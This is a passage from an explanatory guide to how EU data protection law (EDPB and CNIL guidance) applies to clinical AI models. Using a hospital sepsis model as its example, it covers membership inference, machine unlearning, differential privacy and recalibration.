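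The Board gives little weight to contracts that forbid identification. Such contracts may support technical measures, but they are not legal prohibitions, because the parties can change or ignore them. Even a legal ban carries little weight if evidence shows that people break it. The Board also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster, so a file that is anonymous in 2026 may become personal data later.

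Georgia Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026) describes a hospital that shares whole genomes with an independent institute for a rare-disease project. The institute has no key, but a relative's genetic data, held by neither organisation, might identify a patient. The sisters with the rare blood disorder could be identifiable in the same way if the vendor's training data included genetic tests.

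### What the draft guidelines say about AI models

Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate a record that is unique to one person, link the data to other information about the same person, or draw an inference about a person that is both specific and meaningful. If the data fail one of these three criteria, the holder has to investigate further, and they may still turn out to be anonymous.

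The third criterion matters most for AI models, because a parameter file rarely contains separate records. The Board treats a model as data combined to represent correlations, and says that someone might extract new information about a person by prompting it. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests. It must also rely on the data under test and be impossible to draw from general knowledge or data about the general population.

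When nobody can trace how a model reached an inference, the Board suggests comparing a version trained on all the data with one trained without the person's records. If only the first version supports the inference, the model holds information about that person. If both do, the inference comes from what the model learned about other people.

This is close to Feldman's definition of memorisation, so the medical experiments bear on the legal question. A model that predicts a patient's HIV from laboratory results typical of the infection would probably pass, because a version trained without that patient should predict it too. In the audit by Stibbe and colleagues, the model generated depression about as often for patients it had trained on as for comparable patients it had not, which also points towards a pass. The case of the woman with the rare blood disorder points towards a fail, because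 models seldom predicted her sepsis unless they had trained on her record.

The vendor can build the second version for the test only while it still has the records, so it should run the comparison before the deletion date and keep the results. If it has already deleted the records, under the draft it can instead show that the inference could have come from general knowledge, but this is harder for an unusual patient.

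The Board adds that an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large data set, but that it does not count if the attacker cannot tell which of the results is right. A membership test whose flags are correct 3% of the time would probably not count. One whose flags are correct 67% of the time is harder to judge, because the Board requires only enough confidence, in the circumstances, to treat someone differently, and an insurer might act on a 67% chance that someone attended an HIV clinic.

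### What follows if the model is personal data

The hospital or vendor that holds the model then needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for storing and using it, as well as for training it. The holder must secure the parameter file as it would a patient database.

The duties can also arise later, if someone extracts patient data from a model that the vendor believed to be anonymous. The CNIL then expects the vendor to fix the vulnerability and consider whether it has suffered a data breach. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the vendor has 72 hours to notify the authority. The vendor is not necessarily at fault if it tested and documented the model properly and an unforeseeable new technique made the extraction possible.

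The GDPR allows personal data to be transferred outside the European Economic Area (EEA) only under certain conditions, such as a European Commission decision that the destination country protects data adequately, or approved contract clauses. If the parameter file is personal data, these rules apply when the vendor copies it to a server outside the EEA or sells it to a clinic there.

#### Access

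Patients can ask whether a model holds data about them, but it is difficult to find one person's data among billions of parameters. In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), the CNIL explains that each record's contribution spreads across the parameters over many training steps, and that no method can generally identify which parameters relate to one person. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, are an exception because their parameters can contain actual training records, so a hospital that uses one may be storing complete rows of patient data inside the model.

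The CNIL therefore suggests that developers of generative models query the model with a prepared list of prompts, using details the patient supplies. If the hospital still has the training data, it can tell her that it used her record and that the model may have memorised it. If it can neither find nor exclude memorisation, it should tell her that too.

#### Erasure and objection

A patient can demand erasure, for example, after withdrawing consent, after a successful objection, or because the training was unlawful. National law usually requires the hospital to keep her medical record for years, but that duty does not cover the vendor's training copy or the model. A research exception may apply if erasure would seriously impair a study.

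The CNIL wants organisations that still have the training data to consider retraining whenever it is not disproportionate. That depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what a leak would do to the person, and both factors favour retraining when the data are about health. To save money, an organisation may handle several requests in one retraining run. It must respond within one month, or three if the requests are complex or numerous. A hospital on the Toronto researchers' 120-day schedule could miss the deadline if it left every removal to the next planned update.

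The organisation then has to give users the new version, and the CNIL suggests contracts that let them use only an up-to-date version. Without such a clause, the woman's data could stay in forty hospitals' copies of the model after the vendor had removed them from its own.

When retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL's final recommendations call for robust filters on the system's outputs, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. The CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to stop a system from generating personal data, rather than simple blacklists. A filter may protect patients from ordinary users, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't protect them from someone who has the model's file.

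Removal is easiest when the organisation can still match a person to their records, but data minimisation often requires it to delete identifiers. The CNIL says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* that an organisation that cannot identify people need not keep the training data just to answer their requests. The sepsis project can avoid this conflict because the hospital keeps the original records anyway. If the hospital also keeps a list of the admissions it sent, the vendor can delete its copy on time and receive a corrected file when it has to retrain.

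### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

The Board's Opinion also covers what happens when a developer had no legal basis for the training. It sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | Does the model still hold personal data? | Who uses it next? | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The same controller | Authorities decide case by case; the unlawful start counts against a claim of legitimate interest |
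| 2 | Yes | Another controller | The new controller should have checked how the developer trained the model |
| 3 | No | Either | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it |

If the vendor trained its product on the 20,000 admissions without an Article 9 exception and then kept using it, the first scenario would apply. The Board analysed only breaches of Articles 5(1)(a) and 6, but a missing Article 9 exception is at least as serious for patients, so an authority is unlikely to treat it more leniently.

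#### What the buyer of a model has to check

In the second scenario, a hospital buys the vendor's product. The hospital must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, which includes an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The Board suggests asking where the data came from, whether they originated in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check must be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is higher. If the model contains patient notes, the hospital must do much more than accept the vendor's standard assurance.

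The vendor may also present the declaration of conformity that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which states that the system complies with data protection law. The Board says that authorities can consider this declaration but that it is not conclusive, because the vendor writes it.

The Board does not expect the buyer to investigate everything, and a small hospital could not repeat the vendor's privacy tests. But it could reasonably ask the vendor for the names of the source hospitals, the Article 6 basis and Article 9 exception for each, the test results, and a promise to report any later erasure. Under Article 19, the vendor may have to tell its customers about erasures anyway.

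#### Orders to retrain or erase a model

When an authority finds an infringement, it can fine the organisation, temporarily limit the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the data set. If that is not possible, it can order the organisation to erase the whole data set, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and the authority can consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. An offer to retrain can count in the organisation's favour.

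If the vendor had a sound legal basis for using the laboratory values but not the notes, a proportionate order might require it to delete the notes and retrain the model without them. If the vendor kept no record of which data it used for each version, an authority would have fewer alternatives to ordering it to erase the model. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has said it may require a developer to retrain or withdraw a model after a serious leak.

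The US Federal Trade Commission has already used this kind of remedy. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs.

One objection to the third scenario is that a developer can profit from unlawful training if it makes the resulting model anonymous. The Board answers that authorities can still act against the training and the anonymisation, and that a developer's bare assertion of anonymity is not enough. This is only partly convincing, because the GDPR's power to order erasure covers personal data. An authority would find it hard to use that power against a truly anonymous model and might have to rely on a fine. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, says that nobody may use data processed in breach of the rules.

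### Exact unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been used. The exact method is to retrain without them. To remove the record of the woman with the rare blood disorder, the vendor would go back to the version from before any training on the hospital's admissions and repeat the fine-tuning on the other 19,999. Starting from the current version would not work, because its parameters already reflect her record.

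Removing a patient by retraining takes more work under continual learning. Each update starts from the previous version, so the patient's record influences every later version even if it was used only once. If it was used in the first of three updates, the vendor has to redo all three.

Training on separate shards reduces the work. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Machine Unlearning*, and for the sepsis model it would work like this:

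1. Divide the 20,000 admissions at random into 10 shards of 2,000, with all of one patient's admissions in the same shard.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each shard.
3. For each new patient, average the 10 risk scores.
4. When someone asks for removal, delete her records and retrain only the copy that saw them.

One erasure then requires retraining on about 2,000 records instead of 20,000. The saving shrinks when the vendor handles several requests together, because the requests usually fall into different shards. For k requests spread at random, the expected number of affected shards is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

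| Removal requests in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Records to process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 17,600 |

The researchers also divided each shard into slices and saved a copy of the model after training on each added slice, so they could restart from the last copy saved before the deleted record was used. The whole method made removal 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a data set of shopping records and 2.5 times faster on one of house numbers.

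Sharding reduces accuracy, which matters more for medical data than for shopping data. At a 5% sepsis rate, each copy trains on only about 100 sepsis cases, and only one copy in ten trains on a given patient with a rare disorder. Smaller training sets also tend to increase memorisation, so each copy may leak more about its 2,000 patients to anyone who holds the parameter files. Full retraining is the better choice for a small sepsis model that the vendor can retrain in minutes. Sharding makes more sense for a large language model, where one training run can take hours or days.

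### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods change the existing parameters directly. One reverses the training step by moving uphill on the record's loss:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of the record's loss

If the vendor takes too few unlearning steps, the model retains information about the patient. With too many, the model's loss on her data becomes abnormally high, which reveals that someone tried to remove her, and its predictions for similar patients get worse.

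Influence functions aim to calculate the right change. They estimate the parameters that training would have produced without the record:

parameters without the record ≈ old parameters + (1 ÷ n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the record's loss

Here n is the number of training records, and H describes how the slopes of the average loss over those records change with the parameters. The estimate is good for simple models such as logistic regression. In a deep network, H is enormous and the final parameters depend on the path training took, so the estimate can be poor. The CNIL called such techniques promising in 2024 but did not treat them as a general solution.

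Studies that test these methods closely find that they often leave data behind. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost when the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful. Storing the parameters with fewer digits, a common way to run a model on smaller computers, raised that to 83%. The unlearning had moved the parameters so little that rounding reversed much of it. A hospital that compresses the notes model this way for its own server could bring back a patient's details without knowing it.

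Average results can also hide failures for individuals. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues applied a separate membership test to each record, similar to the likelihood-ratio test. They found that commonly used tests had overestimated the protection unlearning gave. Some methods protected certain records while making others easier to detect, including records nobody had asked to remove. An average result would therefore not satisfy the Board, which asks about every person.

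An authority cannot verify from the finished model file alone that a person's data has been removed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different data sets can produce the same parameters, and concluded that a developer can prove only that it followed a suitable procedure. The vendor therefore needs to keep training logs, lists of records and the code for each run. This also favours exact retraining, which is much easier to document than an estimated correction.

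### Deletion can expose the person who asked for it

Even after perfect unlearning, anyone who kept the old model may be able to learn about the removed person by comparing it with the new one. The calculation that revealed a new patient's lactate value also works when a patient is removed. If the average for 101 patients is 2.1 and falls to 2.0 after one patient's record is removed, anyone who saw both averages can calculate that her value was 12.1.

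*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that comparing a model's outputs before and after exact retraining can reveal whether a record was deleted. In several cases, this comparison detected people's records better than an ordinary membership test on the original model. The difference was greatest for models that had not overfitted, which would otherwise have protected people best. Showing users only the predicted label, or training with differential privacy, reduced the risk.

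Simple models can reveal a person's record as well as whether it was in the training data. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues recovered a deleted record almost perfectly by using a linear regression model from before and after the deletion, and they extended the attack to other types of model. A hospital should therefore not assume that removal is safe just because its model is a transparent formula.

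The vendor can reduce the risk by removing several people during a planned update, so that no two versions differ by only one patient. It should also recall the old version from every customer. Neither step helps if a customer has already saved the old file. A patient who objects before training avoids the problem, because no version of the model contains her data.

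## Retraining with differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit each person's influence on the model. This protects even patients who never ask to have their influence removed afterwards through unlearning, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### The definition

Suppose D is the file of 20,000 admissions, and D′ is the same file without the record of the woman with the rare blood disorder. A training program M that uses randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of files that differ in one record, in both directions, and for every set S of possible results:

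Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

S could be all the models that put her sepsis risk above 50%. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so using her record can make such a model at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without it. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the result would not depend on anyone's record, so the program could learn nothing.

δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Researchers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records, which is 0.00005 for the hospital. The definition alone would then permit a program that published each record in full with a probability of 0.00005, or one record on average from the whole file. The noise in private network training does not fail in this abrupt way, as Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Private, fair and accurate*, but a δ well below 1 in 20,000 is still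 the safer choice.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else an attacker knows, and no further calculation on the finished model can weaken it. In theory, hospital staff can therefore query a model trained this way as often as they like without further privacy loss (*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies by Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026).

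### How private training works

The standard algorithm comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). For the sepsis model, each training step would go as follows:

1. **Sample.** The program picks each record with a small probability, say 1%, which gives about 200 records.
2. **Compute gradients.** It calculates a separate gradient for each record, where ordinary training needs only the average.
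3. **Clip.** If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. The woman's record pushed the parameters about five times as hard as that of the man with typical sepsis. If C is the length of his gradient, both now push equally hard.
4. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to the total for each parameter. These numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
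5. **Update.** It divides the result by the expected number of records and takes a step downhill.
6. **Account.** It calculates the privacy spent so far and stops when the total reaches the chosen ε, the privacy budget.

In formulas:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of gradient)

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ expected number of records

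Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from each step, because any given record is absent from 99% of the steps. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) explains that the loss per step falls roughly in proportion to the sampling rate. The moments accountant, the 2016 paper's method of adding up the loss across steps, also gives a much lower total than earlier methods. With 1% sampling, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, it gives ε = 1.26 for 100 passes over the data, where the earlier method gave 9.34. For 400 passes it gives ε = 2.55, about double the loss for four times as much training.

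These figures depend on the sampling rate, so at the same rate they apply equally to 20,000 records and to 2 million. Accuracy suffers more with the smaller dataset because each step averages the noise over fewer records. With 200 records in a step, the averaged noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 4C ÷ 200, or 0.02C. With 20,000 records, it is 0.0002C.

The typical length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. For a 30-parameter scoring formula, the noise is about 22C long, while the records contribute at most 200C. For a language model with 530,000 trainable parameters, the noise is about 2,900C long. Much of it cancels out over thousands of steps, but private training still works best with a lot of data, few trainable parameters and a good starting point.

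Private training also requires the vendor to fix the number of passes over the data in advance, because that number determines how much noise each step needs. The vendor cannot use batch normalisation, a popular technique, because it mixes information from all the records in a step. If the vendor trains ten versions on the same records and keeps the best, the nine discarded runs also count towards the privacy budget.

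### What the guarantee says about membership inference

Suppose a tester flags a patient whenever the model falls into some set S. Pr[M(D) in S] is then the test's true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) in S] its false-positive rate, so the definition gives:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This limit applies to every possible test, including those not yet invented. By the same reasoning, if we ignore δ, an attacker's estimate of the odds that a person was in the data can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. The table shows how sure the attacker can become about a random person in a region where 2% of people were in the training data, and about someone the attacker already thinks has an even chance of being in it.

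| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Attacker starts 2% sure | Attacker starts 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 2.2% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 5% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 29% | 95% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 98% | 99.97% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the formula sets no real limit once ε passes 6.9, because the maximum it gives is then above 100%. A smaller ε can give a much lower limit. One attack on a small language model found 42.5% of its clinical training notes at a 1% false-positive rate. If the developers had trained that model with ε = 1 for each note, no attack could have found more than about 2.7% at the same false-positive rate.

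### The cost of repeated retraining

Each further use of the same records adds to the total privacy loss. Under basic composition, the simplest rule, the ε values add up, as do the δ values. Twelve monthly updates at ε = 1 on the same patients therefore have a total ε of at most 12. If each update uses only that month's new patients, each patient's total ε stays at 1, because later updates don't use their record.

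| Retraining schedule, ε = 1 per update | Updates that use one admission | Highest total ε for that admission |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, always on the same patients | 12 in a year | 12 |
| Monthly, on the latest three months | 3 | 3 |
| Monthly, on that month's new patients | 1 | 1 |
| Every 120 days, on the latest 60 days | At most 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the schedule that worked best in the Toronto hospitals. If a patient returns to hospital, her data can enter a second update, which would raise her total to 2.

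More careful accounting gives lower totals. Mohammadi and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the total grows with the square root of the number of uses. By that rule, twelve updates on the same patients would give a total of about 3.5. The total covers all the versions together, so it also limits what comparing an old version with a new one can reveal.

Using only new patients reduces accuracy. If the hospital's 20,000 admissions covered a year, each month would supply about 1,700, with only about 83 sepsis cases, so the noise would distort each update more. The hospital must also count every use of the records. If it recalibrates the model on the same admissions without adding noise, the guarantee no longer covers what it releases.

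### One record or one patient

The definition compares files that differ in one record, but a patient may have many. If each admission counts as a record and ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with eight admissions weakens to ε = 8. Under the basic formula for groups of records, δ grows even faster, from 0.00001 to as much as 0.09.

Published results often give the weaker guarantee, which covers a record rather than a patient. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients, an average of 4.3 each, and counted each image as a record. By the same arithmetic, their ε of 7.89 for one image becomes about 34 for a patient with 4.3 images. Each patient in their CT dataset had only one scan, so that guarantee covered the patient. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also counts each image as a record.

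The vendor can protect whole patients by combining all of a patient's admissions into one gradient before clipping, or by using only one admission per patient. Either choice leaves less data to learn from. Each patient's guarantee still covers only their own records. If a nurse wrote a patient's name in the notes of the patient's sister, the sister's guarantee limits what leaks from those notes.

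### Accuracy on medical tasks

The table compares ordinary and private training on seven medical tasks. The first two rows come from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, although the CT figures for ordinary training and ε = 8 appear in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues. The next four come from *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), and the last from *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025).

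MCC is a classification score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Dice measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, and F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

| Task and measure | Data set | Ordinary training | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chest X-ray findings, AUROC | 193,311 images | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.89) | 0.831 (ε = 0.29) |
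| Pancreatic cancer on CT, AUROC | 1,625 scans | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.956 (ε = 1.06) |
| 165 classes of CT, MRI and ultrasound image, MCC | 1.3 million images | 0.718 | 0.688 (ε = 8) | 0.650 (ε = 1) |
| Skin lesions needing immediate treatment, MCC | 10,015 images | 0.517 | 0.375 (ε = 8) | 0.156 (ε = 1) |
| Outlining the liver on CT, Dice | 131 scans | 0.916 | 0.747 (ε = 8) | 0.428 (ε = 1) |
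| Outlining liver tumours on CT, Dice | The same 131 scans | 0.284 | 0.030 (ε = 8) | 0.010 (ε = 1) |
| Diagnosis codes from discharge notes, F1 | 44,778 training notes | 0.521 | 0.330 (ε = 6) | 0.258 (ε = 2) |

Models trained on the largest image collections lost the least performance, while the tumour model became useless even at ε = 8. The pancreatic cancer model was an exception among those trained on small data sets, perhaps because it performed almost perfectly without differential privacy.

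The chest X-ray result also depended on pretraining. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues first trained the network on 210,652 X-rays from another collection, whose patients the privacy guarantee does not cover. For that reason, Ziller and colleagues chose not to pretrain on non-public medical data and trained from scratch. A vendor that fine-tunes an existing sepsis model also benefits from earlier training, but the patients whose data trained the original model stay unprotected unless the vendor used differential privacy for that model as well.

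Across the 74 studies, Mohammadi and colleagues found that models often kept clinically acceptable accuracy at ε of about 10, especially in imaging, and often lost a lot of accuracy at about 1. Results were worse on tables of patient data, which most resemble the sepsis model's inputs. In one study, the AUROC fell from about 0.98 to 0.92 at ε = 10 and to 0.70 at ε = 1. Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that the noise may distort predicted probabilities, which matters because the hospital wants to fix the sepsis model's poor calibration. Private recalibration would need far less noise than private fine-tuning because it fits only a few numbers.

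#### Private fine-tuning of language models

Dufour and Duncan compared three ways to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge notes. They fine-tuned it directly with private training, trained it on synthetic notes from a larger private model, and used distillation, in which two larger models train privately on the real notes and the small model learns from their synthetic notes and predictions.

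Distillation was best at ε = 6, with an F1 of 0.33, and direct training was best at ε = 2. Training on synthetic notes alone gave an F1 of about 0.22 at every ε. Distillation took 38 to 49 hours, compared with 3 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

The membership tests had an AUROC of about 0.5 on every private model, which is no better than guessing, and 0.565 on the model trained without differential privacy. On this evidence, the hospital would give up more than a third of its accuracy to stop a weak attack. But the tests did not compare each note with its own baseline, as the likelihood-ratio test does, so they may have missed larger leaks from unusual notes. The formal guarantee also covers those notes, although it was loose at ε = 6.

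Three 2026 papers address other parts of the problem:

- *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* keeps most of a model that links X-rays to reports fixed and privately trains only 263,424 parameters, with a target of ε = 2. The guarantee covers only those parameters.
- *DP-SelFT* (2026) chooses which layers of a language model should receive noisy updates. It makes the choice with privately generated synthetic data, because choosing on the real records would itself use up privacy.
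- *PrivMedChat* (2026) extends private training to every stage of building a medical chatbot, including the later stage in which the model learns which answers people prefer. If any stage used patients' conversations without noise, the guarantee for the other stages would not cover it.

### Effects on small patient groups

Private training limits the kind of learning that helps patients with rare conditions. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 models trained with the woman's record predicted her sepsis, but only 10 of 100 trained without it did. At ε = 1 and ignoring δ, at most 27 of 100 models trained with her record could predict it. A model trained this way would also tend to miss the next patient like her. At ε = 3, the limit is just over 95 of 100, so the guarantee would hardly restrict the memorisation. The limit loosens when the file contains several similar patients, because it applies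 to each record separately.

The measured effects on larger groups are mixed. On chest X-rays at ε = 7.89, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found the largest drop in AUROC for congestion (0.038) and the smallest for fluid around the right lung (0.016). The drop was almost unrelated to the number of examples of each finding, but findings that were hard to detect without differential privacy tended to lose the most.

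Results were less accurate for older patients with or without differential privacy. Stricter privacy guarantees widened this gap, and on the CT scans, results for older patients were noticeably worse at ε of about 1 or below. The researchers concluded that private training mostly did not add to discrimination by age or sex.

That conclusion does not extend to rare diseases, because the groups were large and Dufour and Duncan also left out rare diagnoses. All three of their private methods tended to do worse on less frequent codes, although even the tenth most common code appeared in 5,422 notes. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that examined fairness under differential privacy. Before using a private update, the hospital should therefore check its results separately for patients with rare conditions, as far as patient numbers allow.

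### Can a very weak guarantee still help?

Ziller and colleagues argue that the usual definition of differential privacy guards against an unrealistic attacker. Patients would probably worry less about an attacker who could tell that their scan was in the training data than about one who could rebuild the scan. Rebuilding a scan takes far more information, so adding much less noise may be enough to prevent it.

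The researchers compared three attackers. The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only has to match it. The relaxed attacker lacks the image but has a method that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails. The researchers calculated theoretical limits for these two.

The third attacker, which the researchers call realistic, has no patient data but controls a server that coordinates training across hospitals. This attacker alters the network so that it can calculate an image from that image's gradient. The researchers ran this attack themselves. The table shows the share of images at risk in the set of 131 liver scans.

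| ε | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 8 | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No privacy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 1 billion, the researchers detected no loss of accuracy on the liver or skin data. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

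The accuracy result is a good reason to add a little noise by default, but a claim of anonymity needs much stronger evidence. At ε = 1 billion, the mathematical guarantee is practically meaningless, and the evidence of protection is that one kind of attack failed. The researchers warn that future attacks may come closer to the theoretical limits.

The 100% in the last row also overstates the ordinary risk, because the attacker could make the program process one image at a time. With the real batch size of 3,328, the attack rebuilt fewer than 5% of the images in the largest data set, even without noise. But preventing reconstruction is not enough where being in the training data reveals a diagnosis, as with the HIV clinic.

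### Which ε would a regulator accept?

*FedMamba-IoMT*, a study of security for networked medical devices, found no consensus on the value of ε for healthcare, with recent work using values from 0.1 to 10. *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies* (2026) chose ε = 1.5 with the GDPR in mind, but it was protecting a few counts of patients and samples, which need much less noise than a neural network. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation do not tell organisations when to use differential privacy.

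Differential privacy fits the EDPB's anonymity test well because both concern every individual. The Board suggests comparing two versions of a model, one trained with a person's records and one without. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that differential privacy limits how much any inference can differ between the two. They class it as formal evidence, which holds for any attacker.

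A formal guarantee is useful if a patient requests erasure after the vendor has deleted the training data. The vendor can no longer repeat the comparison for her, but the guarantee already covers her.

Whether the remaining risk is "insignificant" depends on ε and on the setting. At ε = 1 per patient, an attacker who starts 2% sure can reach only about 5%, which a hospital could defend for general admissions. One who starts 50% sure can reach 73%, which is harder to defend for an HIV clinic, where an ε closer to 0.1 would be safer. At ε = 8, which medical studies often treat as reasonable, the vendor cannot use the formula to show that the risk is insignificant and would have to rely mainly on strong attack tests and restricted access, with the noise as a further safeguard.

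An authority would also need to know how the vendor arrived at its figure. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes it hard to judge a vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified, and it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help. The vendor's file should state:

- ε and δ, and whether they apply to a record or a patient
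- the clipping limit, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps
- the accounting method
- every earlier training run and update on the same patients
- which parts of the model the guarantee leaves out

### Private training still needs a lawful basis

Training with differential privacy still processes personal data, because the program has to read a patient's record to compute the gradient it clips. Under the EDPB's draft, producing anonymous data from personal data needs an Article 6 basis and, for health data, an Article 9 exception.

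In the draft, the EDPB presumes that the legal basis and exception for the preceding step also cover anonymisation if it belongs to the same processing activity and serves the same purposes. A hospital that already has grounds to retrain its own sepsis model could rely on them to train a differentially private version. The presumption would not help a vendor that trains its product for all customers, because its purpose is different.

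Anonymising the data immediately and deleting the originals can also favour the organisation in the legitimate interest balancing test. The hospital must still tell patients that it will process their data to produce an anonymous result. It should not call the coded admission records "anonymous" or "de-identified" while anyone could still identify the patients, whatever ε the vendor plans to use.

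## Adapting a model with little or no pooled patient data

Even private training usually needs thousands of patient records in one place. Other methods need fewer records or leave them where they are. A hospital can correct a model's output, update the model automatically during use, or train it locally without the original training data. It can also train jointly with other hospitals, use artificial records, or connect an unchanged model to a searchable set of records. Each method still processes patient data somewhere.

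### Recalibration

A recalibrated model calculates its risk score as before, and a short formula then corrects the score:

p′ = σ(a + b × logit p)

Here p is the risk the model predicts and p′ is the corrected risk. The logit of p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The number a moves all risks up or down, and b spreads them out or draws them together.

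With b = 1 and a = −0.7, a 30% risk becomes about 18%:

1. logit 0.30 = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.85
2. −0.85 − 0.70 = −1.55
3. σ(−1.55) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.55) ≈ 0.18

This correction halves every patient's odds, because e^(−0.7) is about 0.5, so a predicted risk of 9% becomes 4.7%. It would therefore roughly repair the hospital's sepsis model, which now predicts 9% on average instead of 5%.

To find a and b, hospital staff minimise the loss on recent admissions. They need only two values for each admission, the model's score and whether the patient developed sepsis. They can do the work on the hospital's own server and delete the working file after checking the result. No patient record has to go to the vendor, and the hospital keeps only a and b from the process.

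The formula keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot improve the AUROC. If the new analyser inflates the predicted risk of some patients much more than others, recalibration corrects the average but not the errors for individual patients.

#### How it compares with refitting

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested both approaches on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, updating it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. An average quarter had 456 patients and about 60 deaths. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better.

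| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate a only | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate a and b | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

The AUROC of the recalibrated models changed slightly because the researchers calculated it across quarters that had different corrections. Refitting 15 parameters on 60 deaths severely worsened the calibration slope. Refitting matched recalibration only when the researchers used two years of records, so a hospital that refits its model has a reason to keep patient data for longer. However, the original model ranked patients poorly, and a better one might have gained more from refitting.

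Refitting is useful when the relationships between risk factors and outcomes have changed, or when a new test becomes available. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* updated a model that predicts how early pregnancies of unknown location will end. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting lowered it to 0.157. Adding a blood test for progesterone lowered it to 0.150.

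Recalibration can also be insufficient when staff change how often they take measurements. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) compared intensive-care models with and without information on measurement patterns. When the researchers removed half of the measurements, the models that used the patterns lost some of their advantage, and recalibration restored it. With only a quarter of the measurements left, retraining still restored the advantage, but the recalibrated model gave the patterns very little weight.

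#### How many records it takes

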